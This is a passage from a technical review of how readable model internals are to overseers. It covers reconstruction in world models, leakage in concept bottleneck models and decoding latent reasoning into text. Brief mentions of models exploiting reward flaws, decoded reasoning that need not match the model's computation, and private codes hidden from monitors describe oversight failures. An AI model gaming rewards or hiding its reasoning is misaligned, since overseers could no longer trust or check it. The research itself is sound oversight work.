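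This explains why the background matters so much. The decoder can store a still background in its weights, so the state doesn't have to encode it. If the background changes unpredictably, the encoder has to put new information about it into the state at every step to keep the decoder's loss low.

### World models without reconstruction

Removing the decoder's loss leaves the model with too little to learn from. In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) replaced that loss with a JEPA-style prediction task. A feature extractor turns each image into a vector, and a predictor uses the memory to predict the next image's vector. The model could make this task trivial by giving every image the same vector. To prevent that, the prediction loss does not adjust the target vector, and the predictor learns faster than the feature extractor.

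Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2 percent on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, with a million steps of experience. The score gives extra weight to rare achievements. DreamerV3 had a published score of 14.5 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier methods without reconstruction had done much worse. MuDreamer, which learns by predicting actions and future rewards, scored 7.3 percent, and DreamerPro, which compares altered views of the same image, had a published score of 4.7 percent. With neither the new prediction task nor reconstruction, Dreamer-CDP scored 3.2 percent.

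DreamerV3 collected more total reward (11.7 against 9.8), so the two systems are about equal only on the measure that favours rare achievements. The result still shows that a world model can learn this game without reconstructing its input. The earlier failures came at least partly from the methods used in place of reconstruction.

Reconstruction may be more valuable when the task is unknown during training. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let agents explore without task rewards, guided by one of 24 measures of curiosity, novelty or control over their surroundings. They then trained policies for particular tasks inside the resulting world models. Before any practice on those tasks, DreamerV3, which reconstructs its inputs, generally performed better than two variants without reconstruction, on simulated robots and on a faster version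 of the game Crafter. After 500,000 steps of practice, the best agent on that game also used reconstruction and scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch.

There were exceptions. On the same game, agents that sought control over their surroundings did better without reconstruction, and one of the other variants transferred well between walking tasks when given joint measurements instead of images. Keller and colleagues warn that the three systems also differ in their auxiliary predictors and loss scales, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decoder. The comparison's overall result agrees with the theory that a representation needs more bits to support a wider range of tasks.

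### Moving backgrounds

The agents in those experiments saw few irrelevant changes. In *Contrastive World Models*, Li (2026) varied the background in three simulated robot tasks and compared three world models that differed only in how they learned their states. The first was Dreamer. The second used the current state to predict how a slowly updated encoder would represent a future image. The third, Li's contrastive method, used the state and a series of actions to pick out patches of the true future image from patches of other images.

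Li motivates the contrastive method with an identity. For an ideal decoder, the average log-probability of the image O given the state S is

E[ln p(O|S)] = I(O;S) − H(O).

The entropy of the image, H(O), does not depend on the model, so training the decoder rewards keeping any information about the image, whether or not it concerns the robot. The contrastive loss also rewards keeping this information, but only until the state can reliably distinguish the true future from the alternatives.

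With a still background, all three methods eventually performed about equally well. When Li added coloured balls moving behind the robot, the contrastive method matched or outperformed Dreamer on two of the three tasks, and its advantage was clearest in making a simulated cheetah run. With natural videos in the background, Dreamer made no significant progress, and the contrastive method did substantially better on every task. The contrastive method also took less time per training step because it had no decoder to train.

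The second method had no decoder either, yet it failed with both kinds of moving background. Li suggests that it learned to predict the distracting motion instead of the robot's. So removing reconstruction is not enough, because the target that replaces it can also reward irrelevant information. Li ran each experiment three times, using an older Dreamer design.

Later designs show a similar weakness, though not on every task. In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) tested DreamerV3 on six robot tasks with a randomly chosen photographic background at every step. Its return, the total reward in an episode, fell from an average of 777 to 397. It fell from 849 to 125 on balancing a pole, but barely changed on keeping a walking robot upright, from 977 to 966.

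Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, examined the states to see what had displaced the task information. They built an environment in which the agent's actions changed an object's shape, size and colour, while its position and the background were random. Probes could read the random position from DreamerV3's state with almost no error. They could also read the shape at first, but their accuracy on shape collapsed after the model had imagined 15 steps without new images. An overseer who probed only the first state would have found both the useful shape and the useless position, with no sign that the shape information would soon disappear.

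### Reconstructing only the relevant regions

STARWM, proposed by Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, keeps a decoder but limits which parts of the image the world model has to reconstruct. An attention module selects the regions that matter and sends them to the dynamics model. A separate stream handles the rest, and the agent ignores that stream when predicting the future. The reconstruction loss does not update the attention module, so a large background cannot draw attention merely because it contributes many pixel errors.

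Two other objectives train the module. One trains it to find regions from which the agent's last action can be inferred, such as a moving leg. The other favours content that stays similar from one frame to the next but differs between episodes. In the environment with random positions, STARWM kept shape, size and colour almost perfectly through 15 imagined steps and discarded most of the information about position. When position became predictable, STARWM kept it too. On robot tasks, it matched DreamerV3 when the background was still and did much better when the background moved.

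However, the filter can remove things the task needs. In one task, the agent has to catch a ball in a cup. The ball moves only passively, so neither objective reliably marks it as relevant. The return was 98 with random background frames and 114 with continuous video, and training the attention module to predict rewards as well raised these to 303 and 304. In another task, the agent has to reach a fixed target. The filter kept the target when the background frames were random, but a continuous video was as consistent within an episode as the target and drew attention away from it. The return fell from 690 with random frames to 391 with continuous video, and adding reward prediction raised the continuous-video return to 789.

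TaskSense applies a similar filter to the image before encoding it and reconstructs only what passes through. With random backgrounds, its average return was 490, compared with DreamerV3's 397. With still backgrounds, its average was about 9 percent lower than DreamerV3's (708 against 777), and on one running task it returned 474 against 724. Islam and Huber nevertheless describe the two systems as matched in still scenes.

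These filters bring back the overseer's original problem, because an overseer may ask about something that can't be identified as relevant from the actions or rewards. For example, a robot could do its task well with a state that omits a bystander it never touches.

### Viewing predicted futures

A decoder lets an overseer turn a world model's predicted future states into pictures. This could be more useful than reconstructing the current image, because the predictions come from the model's own computation. The pictures might show, for example, that a robot's model predicts a clear path when a person is about to cross it.

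An overseer can get such pictures without training the world model to reconstruct, by adding a decoder later that doesn't affect the model's performance. Hauri and Zenke trained a decoder for Dreamer-CDP purely to visualise the states, without letting its errors change the world model. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, did the same for frozen image encoders, using 115,000 photographs to train each decoder. Pictures rebuilt from SigLIP2 were significantly more faithful than those from SigLIP, an encoder with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and predict hidden content. Training can therefore preserve more visual detail without a pixel loss.

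The pictures may still mislead, because a decoder has learned what typical scenes look like and may draw a plausible object where the state contains only a hint of one. STARWM's reconstructions of the current image also include the background stream, which the dynamics model never receives, so a person could appear clearly in the reconstruction but be absent from the state that guides the robot's actions.

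An accurate reconstruction doesn't show which information a model uses. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) gave three multimodal models pictures that contradicted common knowledge, then reconstructed the images from the models' final layers. The reconstructions preserved the objects, their layout and the surprising detail, but the paper concludes that the models could not or did not use that detail. An overseer who saw the reconstructions might wrongly assume that the models had used it.

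In *Lost in Embeddings* (2025), image patches that were hard to reconstruct from a vision-language model's representation contributed to wrong answers about text on objects. An overseer could therefore use a map of reconstruction errors to spot when the model has lost a detail it needs, although the paper did not test whether such a map improves decisions.

These studies report task performance, image fidelity or what probes can read, but none tests whether a person or an automated monitor catches more errors after seeing the predicted frames decoded from a model. In a useful experiment, overseers would try to predict an agent's failures, with some seeing only the camera images and others also seeing the predicted frames. The experiment would also need to compare decoders trained with the model against decoders added afterwards.

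## Unintended information in readable concepts

A decoded picture leaves the overseer to work out which details the model relied on. Another way to make a model readable is to have it base its decision on a short list of properties that people already have names for. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, the model reports that the bird has black wings and a hooked bill, then names the species from those properties. The list often looks more complete than it is, because the numbers behind the names can carry other information to the step that names the species. Researchers call this leakage.

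### From input to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages:

1. A concept encoder reads the input and gives each named concept a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the concept is present.
2. A label predictor, often a single linear layer, computes the answer from the scores alone.

Training requires examples that people have labelled with both concepts and answers. CUB, a standard dataset, contains photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes.

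An overseer can read the scores and also correct them, which is called intervening. If the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.2 and the wings are black, the overseer can set the score to 1, and the label predictor computes a new answer. If the model uses the concepts as their names suggest, accurate corrections should improve its answers.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two stages. In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept labels, and the label predictor learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, the label predictor learns from the finished encoder's scores. Joint training adjusts both stages at once to minimise

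λ × concept loss + task loss.

This has the same form as the cat-and-dog objective, with named concepts in place of the photograph. Joint training is the only one of the three methods in which the task loss can change the encoder.

### What a score can hide

Suppose a dataset contains four equally common species, and "black wings" is the only concept. Joint training might produce these scores:

| Species | Black wings? | Score |
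|---|---|---|
| Raven | Yes | 0.74 |
| Crow | Yes | 0.71 |
| Egret | No | 0.29 |
| Swan | No | 0.26 |

An overseer who reads any score above 0.5 as "yes" will find every concept prediction correct. But the label predictor receives the exact scores, which differ for each species, so it can identify all four. The true concept only separates the species into two pairs, so a model that used only that concept would be right half the time.

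Minimizing the two losses together encourages this leak. If the concept loss is the usual negative logarithm, giving a crow 0.71 instead of 0.74 raises its concept loss by 0.04 nats. Telling crows from ravens lowers the task loss by up to 0.69 nats per bird, so the leak can lower the combined loss even at λ = 10. Pushing both scores towards 1 may not stop the leak, because a label predictor with large enough weights can also distinguish 0.991 from 0.994.

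Interventions would expose the problem. If the overseer correctly sets "black wings" to 1 for every raven and crow, the label predictor receives the same score for both species. It has learned that the highest scores mean ravens, so it labels all these birds as ravens, and its accuracy on them falls from 100 to 50 percent.

### Two measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing each score with the true concept it stands for. Let cᵢ be the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ the model's score and y the answer. Their concepts-task leakage is

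CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)).

In the bird example, the species has two bits of entropy. The true concept carries one of them and the score carries both, so the leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, covers what the scores reveal about one another:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

True concepts are often related; for example, black wings and a black tail tend to occur together. Subtracting the second term avoids penalising a model for reflecting these relationships.

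Parisini and colleagues checked these measures against the harm that interventions do. They calculated this harm as the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given the same concepts. In one test with pictures of simple shapes, two models both had perfect accuracy on concepts and answers. When they were given the true concepts, the first model's accuracy on answers didn't change, but the second's fell by 67 percentage points. Their training differed only in the weight on the concept loss, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Accuracy before the intervention didn't distinguish the two models, but both leakage measures were higher for the second.

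Across eight dataset settings, the harm from interventions had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with concepts-task leakage, 0.41 to 0.86 with interconcept leakage, and −0.06 to 0.82 with an older measure. Leakage generally fell as the weight on the concept loss rose, but levelled off above zero. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear label predictor for a task that depended nonlinearly on the concepts increased it in 7 of 9. In that case, the encoder apparently does part of the label predictor's computation and encodes the result in the concept scores.

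Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure what the scores reveal about the answer to someone who already knows all the true concepts:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c).

For the four birds, the measure is one bit, because knowing that the wings are black leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species and the exact score removes it. Makonnen and colleagues estimate the measure by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing their average losses.

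They tested the estimate on synthetic data, where they controlled leakage by building each score from the features that determined the concepts and some that did not. As they reduced the number of leaking features, the estimate fell in nearly every setting. Its reliability depended on the classifier. Boosted decision trees worked best, while random forests often gave negative estimates, even though true mutual information cannot be negative. Only a preliminary experiment, also on synthetic data, used scores from a trained concept bottleneck model. In that experiment, leakage fell as the weight on the concept loss rose.

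The two measures can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose two concepts are independent fair coin flips, and the answer is yes if either is present. When Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task of this form with a low weight on the concept loss, the scores for the first concept followed the answer more closely than the concept itself. If such a score revealed the answer exactly, its concepts-task leakage would be 0.62. Makonnen and colleagues' measure would be zero, because the two true concepts already determine the answer. Their measure suits an overseer who wants to know whether anything outside the list of concepts affects the answer, but an overseer who wants to rely on one particular score needs to measure concepts-task leakage.

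Parisini and colleagues treat models that round their scores to yes or no as free of leakage by construction, but Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found rounded scores still leak, but less. Different definitions may explain the disagreement, since Parisini and colleagues also train the encoder in their rounded models without the task loss. A yes-or-no score can still carry extra information through its mistakes, for example if the encoder wrongly detects black wings in only one species.

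### Nothing keeps other information out

Both measures detect leakage after training. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace it to the training objective in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The concept loss trains zⱼ, the part of the representation assigned to a concept, to contain everything needed to predict that concept, but no term penalises it for containing anything else. zⱼ could encode the whole photograph and still minimise the concept loss. In Achille and Soatto's terms, training makes zⱼ sufficient for its concept but does not make it minimal.

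Their remedy adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information zⱼ holds about the input beyond its own concept. In practice, the penalty compares zⱼ with a value computed from the concept label alone. For yes-or-no concepts, that value is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Up to constant factors, training then minimises

task loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σⱼ (zⱼ − target(cⱼ))².

Ravens and crows have the same target, so the penalty pulls their representations together. The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes small remaining differences hard to use.

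This reverses the usual reconstruction requirement. The representation must be predictable from the concept label, which rewards removing information instead of keeping it.

Almudévar and colleagues compared ordinary concept bottleneck models with their own models on five image datasets, leaving some relevant attributes off each concept list. They trained classifiers to predict the missing attributes. In the table, leakage is the percentage of uncertainty about these attributes that the representation removed, beyond what the listed concepts revealed. The penalised models are those with the largest γ.

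| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

In the first two datasets, which show artificial arrangements of objects, the listed concepts provide little information about the answer, and nearly all of the ordinary models' accuracy depended on leakage. In the three collections of natural images, the penalty lowered answer accuracy by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points and concept accuracy by at most half a point. It removed little of the measured leakage on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for highly varied images.

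A smaller penalty reduced accuracy less, but the results also show a weakness in how leakage was measured. On Shapes3D, the smallest γ reduced measured leakage to 2.5 percent while task accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The strictly penalised model reached only 30 percent accuracy, so the mildly penalised one must still have been getting most of its accuracy from information outside the concepts. The measurement covered only the colours of the floor and wall, whereas the task was to name an object's shape, so the representation probably leaked the shape itself.

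The penalty also made interventions more reliable. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting many concepts could increase an ordinary model's error, as with the ravens and crows. Models with a small or medium penalty responded best, especially when the researchers corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, they all responded about equally well.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower task accuracy should not count against their method, because it means predictions rely less on information outside the concepts. The lower accuracy is still a loss of capability, and its size depends on how much the concept list leaves out.

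### When the list is incomplete

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that most concept lists leave out a great deal. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can name in advance every property that a future task will need. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales must either get that information some other way or make mistakes. The list is incomplete when I(Y;X|C) is above zero, meaning that the input X contains information about the answer Y that the concepts C do not. A model that uses only the concepts loses that information, however well it is trained.

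Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes benign leakage from harmful leakage. The representation should have one part for each concept, which interventions change, and a remainder R, which they leave alone. Leakage is benign if R supplies the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and if the model takes its information about each concept only from that concept's part. A clinician could then correct a concept without accidentally altering something else.

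To encourage this, training adds a second task loss, computed after replacing every concept with its true value. In the bird example, ravens and crows would then both score 1. The model can lower the new loss only by storing the difference between them somewhere the correction does not overwrite. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this loss maximises the information R contains about the answer beyond what the concepts provide. There is no such proof that information about each concept will stay in its own part. Espinosa Zarlenga attributes that separation to neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions.

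The main experiment used CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model trained independently on those concepts, with little or no leakage, identified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled activations and the new loss identified 73.3 percent. The two predicted the concepts almost equally well, with AUROC scores of 93.9 and 93.7, but the leaky model gained more from interventions. Without the new loss, some leaky models barely responded to interventions, so leakage can be harmful if training does not control where it goes.

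These results seriously challenge the view that designers should remove all leakage, since the non-leaky model misclassified more than half of the birds on this task. They also challenge the claim that leakage makes a model less interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this claim unfalsifiable as usually stated, because its proponents rarely define interpretability in a way that experiments could test. On the measures they do use, the leaky model did as well or better. Its label predictor also relied on similar concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were on the same activations as in the non-leaky model. The overlap was 4.5 between two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points, and only 2.0 between the non-leaky model and a leaky model trained without the added loss.

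But some definitions of interpretability can be tested. Parisini and colleagues call a concept bottleneck model interpretable if its output can be traced uniquely to its concepts. By that definition, the leaky bird model is less interpretable, since two birds with identical scores on all 22 concepts can receive different answers. Researchers could also show people only the concept scores and ask them to predict the model's answer. Espinosa Zarlenga responds that an incomplete list of concepts limits the explanations of any model, leaky or not. That is true of explaining which species a bird belongs to, but a non-leaky model's concepts are enough to explain why the model gave its answer, even when the answer is wrong.

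The similarity in the largest weights is not conclusive either, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Good responses to interventions can also be misleading. Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. When training included such corrections, the vector matching the truth carried more information about the answer than the other vector in two of five datasets. Correcting a concept could therefore improve the answer partly by giving the label predictor information unrelated to the concept's name.

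Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes evidence of spread in the score for grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for the wrong reason. Benign leakage would move that evidence to the unlabelled activations, so the doctor could correct the grade safely but still couldn't see that the model had found evidence of spread.

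### Correct reconstructions with the wrong names

The models discussed so far learned their concepts from labels. When nobody labels the concepts, they may not mean what their names suggest, even if the input must be reconstructible from them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains why in a review of reasoning shortcuts, which are cases where a model reaches the right answers through wrongly assigned concepts.

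Their simplest example is a model that adds handwritten digits. A neural network assigns a number to each image, and a fixed rule adds the two numbers. Training supplies only the correct sums. Suppose there are just two training examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. All three of these assignments fit:

| Image | Intended | Merged | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
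| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum for 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sum for 3 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Requiring a decoder to redraw each image from its assigned number during training rules out the merged assignment, because the decoder would have to draw both a 2 and a 5 from the number 4. The relabelled assignment is still possible, because each digit has its own number and the decoder can learn to draw a 2 whenever it receives a 4. The model then gets the sums and the pictures right even though every number it assigns is wrong.

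Any one-to-one relabelling of the concepts is reversible, so it doesn't change their mutual information with the input. A decoder trained with the model can learn to undo the relabelling, so no reconstruction score can reveal it. The verbalizer and reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder could likewise learn a private code.

Wrong names can matter a great deal when concepts are reused for another purpose. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving model that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. Confusing the two doesn't affect its decisions, because either one means stop. But if engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might fail to stop for pedestrians.

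More informative training data can make the model read the digits correctly. Adding a pair of 5s with the sum 10 forces it to read 5 correctly, which determines 4. A 5 and a 3 with the sum 8 then determine 3, and therefore 2. Labelling the concepts directly also works, but it can be expensive, and in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts.

Reconstruction needs no such labels, but Marconato and colleagues note that the decoder makes the model larger, slower and harder to train. It also works only if different concepts look different and the model can separate them from their surroundings. Someone may have to outline the objects in a street scene before the model can redraw a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for such complex images, and their survey of results lists only tests on digit arithmetic.

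### Who else can read the activations

Information a model keeps for an overseer is also available to anyone else who obtains its activations, such as an intruder who copies a log. Fano's inequality limits an intruder's accuracy in the same way as a monitor's. A representation that contains enough information for a reliable monitor also contains enough for an intruder with a similar decoder.

Almudévar and colleagues measured how much information their models kept about attributes that neither the task nor the concepts required. They trained classifiers to recover each attribute from the models' representations. The representation in an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 7.4 percent of the uncertainty about an object's vertical position in MPI3D and 20.6 percent of the uncertainty about orientation in Shapes3D. For concept embedding models, the figures were 15.5 and 40.9 percent. The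 penalty on extra information reduced the figures for both attributes to zero, even at the smallest γ. At that setting, task accuracy fell from 99.9 to 92.7 percent on MPI3D and did not fall on Shapes3D. Removing irrelevant attributes therefore reduced accuracy much less than removing everything outside the concept list.

An object's position is not a private trait, and a stronger classifier might have recovered information where these classifiers detected none. But the training objective of an ordinary concept bottleneck model has no term that would treat a patient's age or sex differently from an object's position when the task does not require them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about privacy and fairness are legitimate, but argues that they apply to neural networks in general.

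SIPIT can recover a language model's whole prompt from one layer's activations, so a log of those activations needs the same protection as the prompt itself, including any names or medical details in it. Training a model to make certain facts easy to read would also make them easier for an intruder to read.

A hospital, for example, could store only the rounded concept scores for each decision and delete all other activations. An intruder could then recover only what those scores reveal. But if the model relies on leakage, an auditor may be unable to explain the decision from the log.

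## Training hidden reasoning to be translated into text

A list of concepts describes what a model has found in its input, but not how the model reaches its answer. Many language models write out reasoning that shows some of this process, although it doesn't always match their actual computation. Still, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) note in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* that written reasoning has helped reveal models exploiting flaws in their rewards.

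Latent reasoning removes this text, because the model feeds its last vector back in without first turning it into a token. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits to the next step, while a vector can carry far more, so a few vectors might replace a long passage. Leading reasoning models can write thousands of tokens for one question, so latent reasoning could save many steps. But an overseer would have only unlabelled numbers to read.

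### One model, two losses

Zhao and colleagues tried to keep both the saving and the text. Their method, Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning, trains one model to reason in vectors and to translate them on request:

1. The model reads the question, with an image if there is one, and a marker that opens the reasoning.
2. It appends its final-layer vector at the last position to the input, as if the vector were the next token. It repeats this a fixed number of times, six in the main arithmetic experiments.
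3. After a closing marker, it writes the answer, with both the question and the vectors in view.
4. In a separate pass, the same model receives the vectors and an instruction to decode them, and writes out the reasoning.

Let Q be the question with any image, Z the vectors, A the correct answer and C the reference reasoning. Training minimises

total loss = −(1/|A|) log p(A|Q,Z) − (1/|C|) log p(C|Z),

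where |A| and |C| are lengths in tokens. The first term is the answer loss and the second is the decoding loss.

The decoding loss leaves out the question, Q, so the vectors must carry everything the reasoning mentions. To decode "3 × 10 = 30", the model must find the 3 and the 10 in the vectors, even though it doesn't need them there to answer, since it can read both from the question. But neither loss term forces the model to base its answer on the vectors, because it can also work from the question.

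### Effects on accuracy

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that handles images and text, on 100,000 examples with reference reasoning. The table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.86 | 49.9 |
| Trained to write its reasoning | 61.25 | 218.8 |
| Heima, with separate decoders | 60.94 | 22.8 |
| Latent reasoning, answer loss only | 61.50 | 15.6 |
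| Latent reasoning, both losses | 63.72 | 15.7 |

The last two rows are the best test of how readability affects accuracy, since they differ only in the decoding loss. Adding it raised average accuracy by 2.2 percentage points and improved scores on five of the six benchmarks. It also added computation to each training step, and the results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs. With a 7B model, the method's gain over the original was only 0.11 points, and no version with the answer loss alone was tested for comparison.

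Zhao and colleagues' earlier experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and 385,000 arithmetic problems with reasoning generated by GPT-4. GSM8k tests similar problems, and the other three benchmarks test how well the training transfers. The two-stage method first trains the model to decode each reference step from its own vector, then to decode the whole reasoning at once from six vectors.

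| Training | GSM8k | GSM-Hard | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, both losses | 35.03 | 8.04 | 70.00 | 46.33 |
| One stage, answer loss only | 33.97 | 7.73 | 64.44 | 40.33 |
| Two stages | 42.46 | 9.78 | 81.67 | 49.67 |
| Two stages, no decoding of single steps | 37.98 | 8.34 | 76.11 | 52.67 |
| Written reasoning | 64.06 | 15.85 | 98.33 | 66.67 |
| Written reasoning, cut off after six tokens | 10.31 | 2.43 | 50.00 | 50.67 |

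In the one-stage version, the decoding loss helped on every benchmark, though by only about one point on GSM8k. The two-stage results are less uniform, because dropping the single-step decoding raised accuracy on SVAMP by three points. Another variant, which kept one vector per step throughout training, reached 58.33 percent on SVAMP with a single reasoning vector but only 26.33 percent with five. The higher figure is the best of five reasoning lengths, chosen by their test results. SVAMP may need too little reasoning to benefit from supervised steps, since the written-reasoning model scored 42.00 percent on it with no reasoning.

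Switching from written to latent reasoning reduced accuracy far more than making the latent reasoning readable did. The best latent version scored about 22 points below written reasoning on GSM8k. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to length, because the written-reasoning model used more than 150 tokens per question and its accuracy fell to 10.31 percent when they allowed it only six. But that model had learned to write full solutions, so cutting it off after six tokens doesn't show how accurate a model trained to be brief would be. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained the same base model to write its reasoning for the same kind of problem, and it was 59.4 percent accurate with about 30 tokens, including the answer. Adding more latent vectors didn't clearly help either, since going from six to eight in a shorter training run left accuracy on GSM8k almost unchanged.

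### Why a readability loss can help

The decoding loss can raise accuracy because it supervises the intermediate steps. A model trained on the answer loss alone gets no direct guidance on what its vectors should contain, whereas the decoding loss provides that guidance from the reference reasoning. Comparing models trained with and without the decoding loss therefore doesn't separate the benefit of readability from the benefit of extra supervision.

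*KAVA* (Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues, 2025) obtained a similar benefit without readable text. The model acts as its own teacher. It first processes the full written reasoning and stores keys and values, the internal vectors used to process later tokens. An algorithm discards most of them, and the model is trained to produce keys and values like the remaining ones in its latent steps. A 0.5B model trained this way reached 46.9 percent accuracy on GSM8k, compared with 37.5 percent for CODI, a latent method that matches the teacher only at one token just before the answer. When the training reasoning used full sentences instead of bare equations, KAVA scored 44.4 percent and CODI 20.2 percent. The two methods also generate their vectors differently, so the difference in supervision may not explain the whole gap.

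A decoding loss also improved accuracy in *LatentRAG* (Zheng and Worring, 2026), a system that answers questions by searching documents and uses vectors for both its reasoning and its search queries. When Zheng and Worring removed this loss, which trains the translation of those vectors into text, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer fell from 43.46 to 40.61 percent. An overseer can skip the translation when it isn't needed, which cuts answering time from 1.97 to 0.59 seconds. The system with written reasoning that supplied the training examples took 5.37 seconds.

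Designers can also keep a decoder from changing the model. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the vectors with tokens from a special vocabulary and trained a separate decoder to translate them. During fine-tuning, the decoder's errors did not affect the model. During later reinforcement learning, however, the model earned a reward if a second language model, given the question and the decoded text, reached the right answer. This rewards text that leads to the right answer, whether or not it describes how the first model reasoned.

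All four methods need written reasoning to learn from. GPT-4 provided it for the arithmetic problems, and an existing search system provided it for LatentRAG. A model that learns by trial and error to solve problems that no available teacher can solve would have no such text, so the gain from supervision might disappear. Requiring the vectors to match one written solution might then make the model less capable, especially if it could find a better method that is hard to put into words.

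Reconstructing the question requires no reference steps. In *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the model produces 16 vectors for each test question and tries to rebuild the question from them. The method adjusts a small set of added weights 16 times to improve the reconstruction, then resets those weights after the model answers. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B solved 22 with this method and 17 with a latent method that lacked the reconstruction check. But the adjusted model answers from the question itself, not from the vectors, and vectors that merely copied the question would reconstruct it perfectly. The reconstruction does not show an overseer the reasoning steps, and Yuan and colleagues call it a structural check, not a certificate of correctness.

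### Whether the model needs its latent steps

Translating the vectors helps explain an answer only if the model uses them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether it does in CODI and in Coconut, an earlier system that gradually replaces written steps with vectors during training. They stopped the reasoning after zero to five of the six vectors and checked whether the answer changed. On two datasets of logic problems, the answer almost never changed, even with no vectors. Models with written reasoning needed 47 to 98 percent of their steps to settle on an answer.

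The latent models had still outperformed models that answer immediately on some of these problems. To find out why, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer immediately, after written reasoning, and after latent reasoning. On the logic problems, immediate answers scored within 0.4 percentage points of answers after latent reasoning. The earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from training on reasoning steps, not from the vectors the model computes when answering. On arithmetic, written reasoning beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points, and in two of the four models immediate answers were also slightly better than latent ones.

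Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that the answers of other latent models depend similarly weakly on their latent vectors. Removing every vector changed only 10.7 percent of answers. Replacing the vectors with those from another problem changed 2.5 percent, whereas replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95 percent. Small edits designed to favour the correct answer changed 21.5 to 24.1 percent of answers, so the vectors can affect the output. The paper concludes that the vectors faithfully encode the reasoning, but the removal test suggests that the model could usually reach the same answer from the question alone.

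### Recovering and checking the steps

In the original Coconut and CODI models, answers to arithmetic problems did depend on at least some of the vectors, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning in the vectors. They compared each vector with the model's output vocabulary and listed the ten closest tokens. They then searched these tokens for a complete correct solution, working backwards from the answer. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. They looked for 70, then for the 30 and 40 that add up to it, and then for the numbers that multiply to give those.

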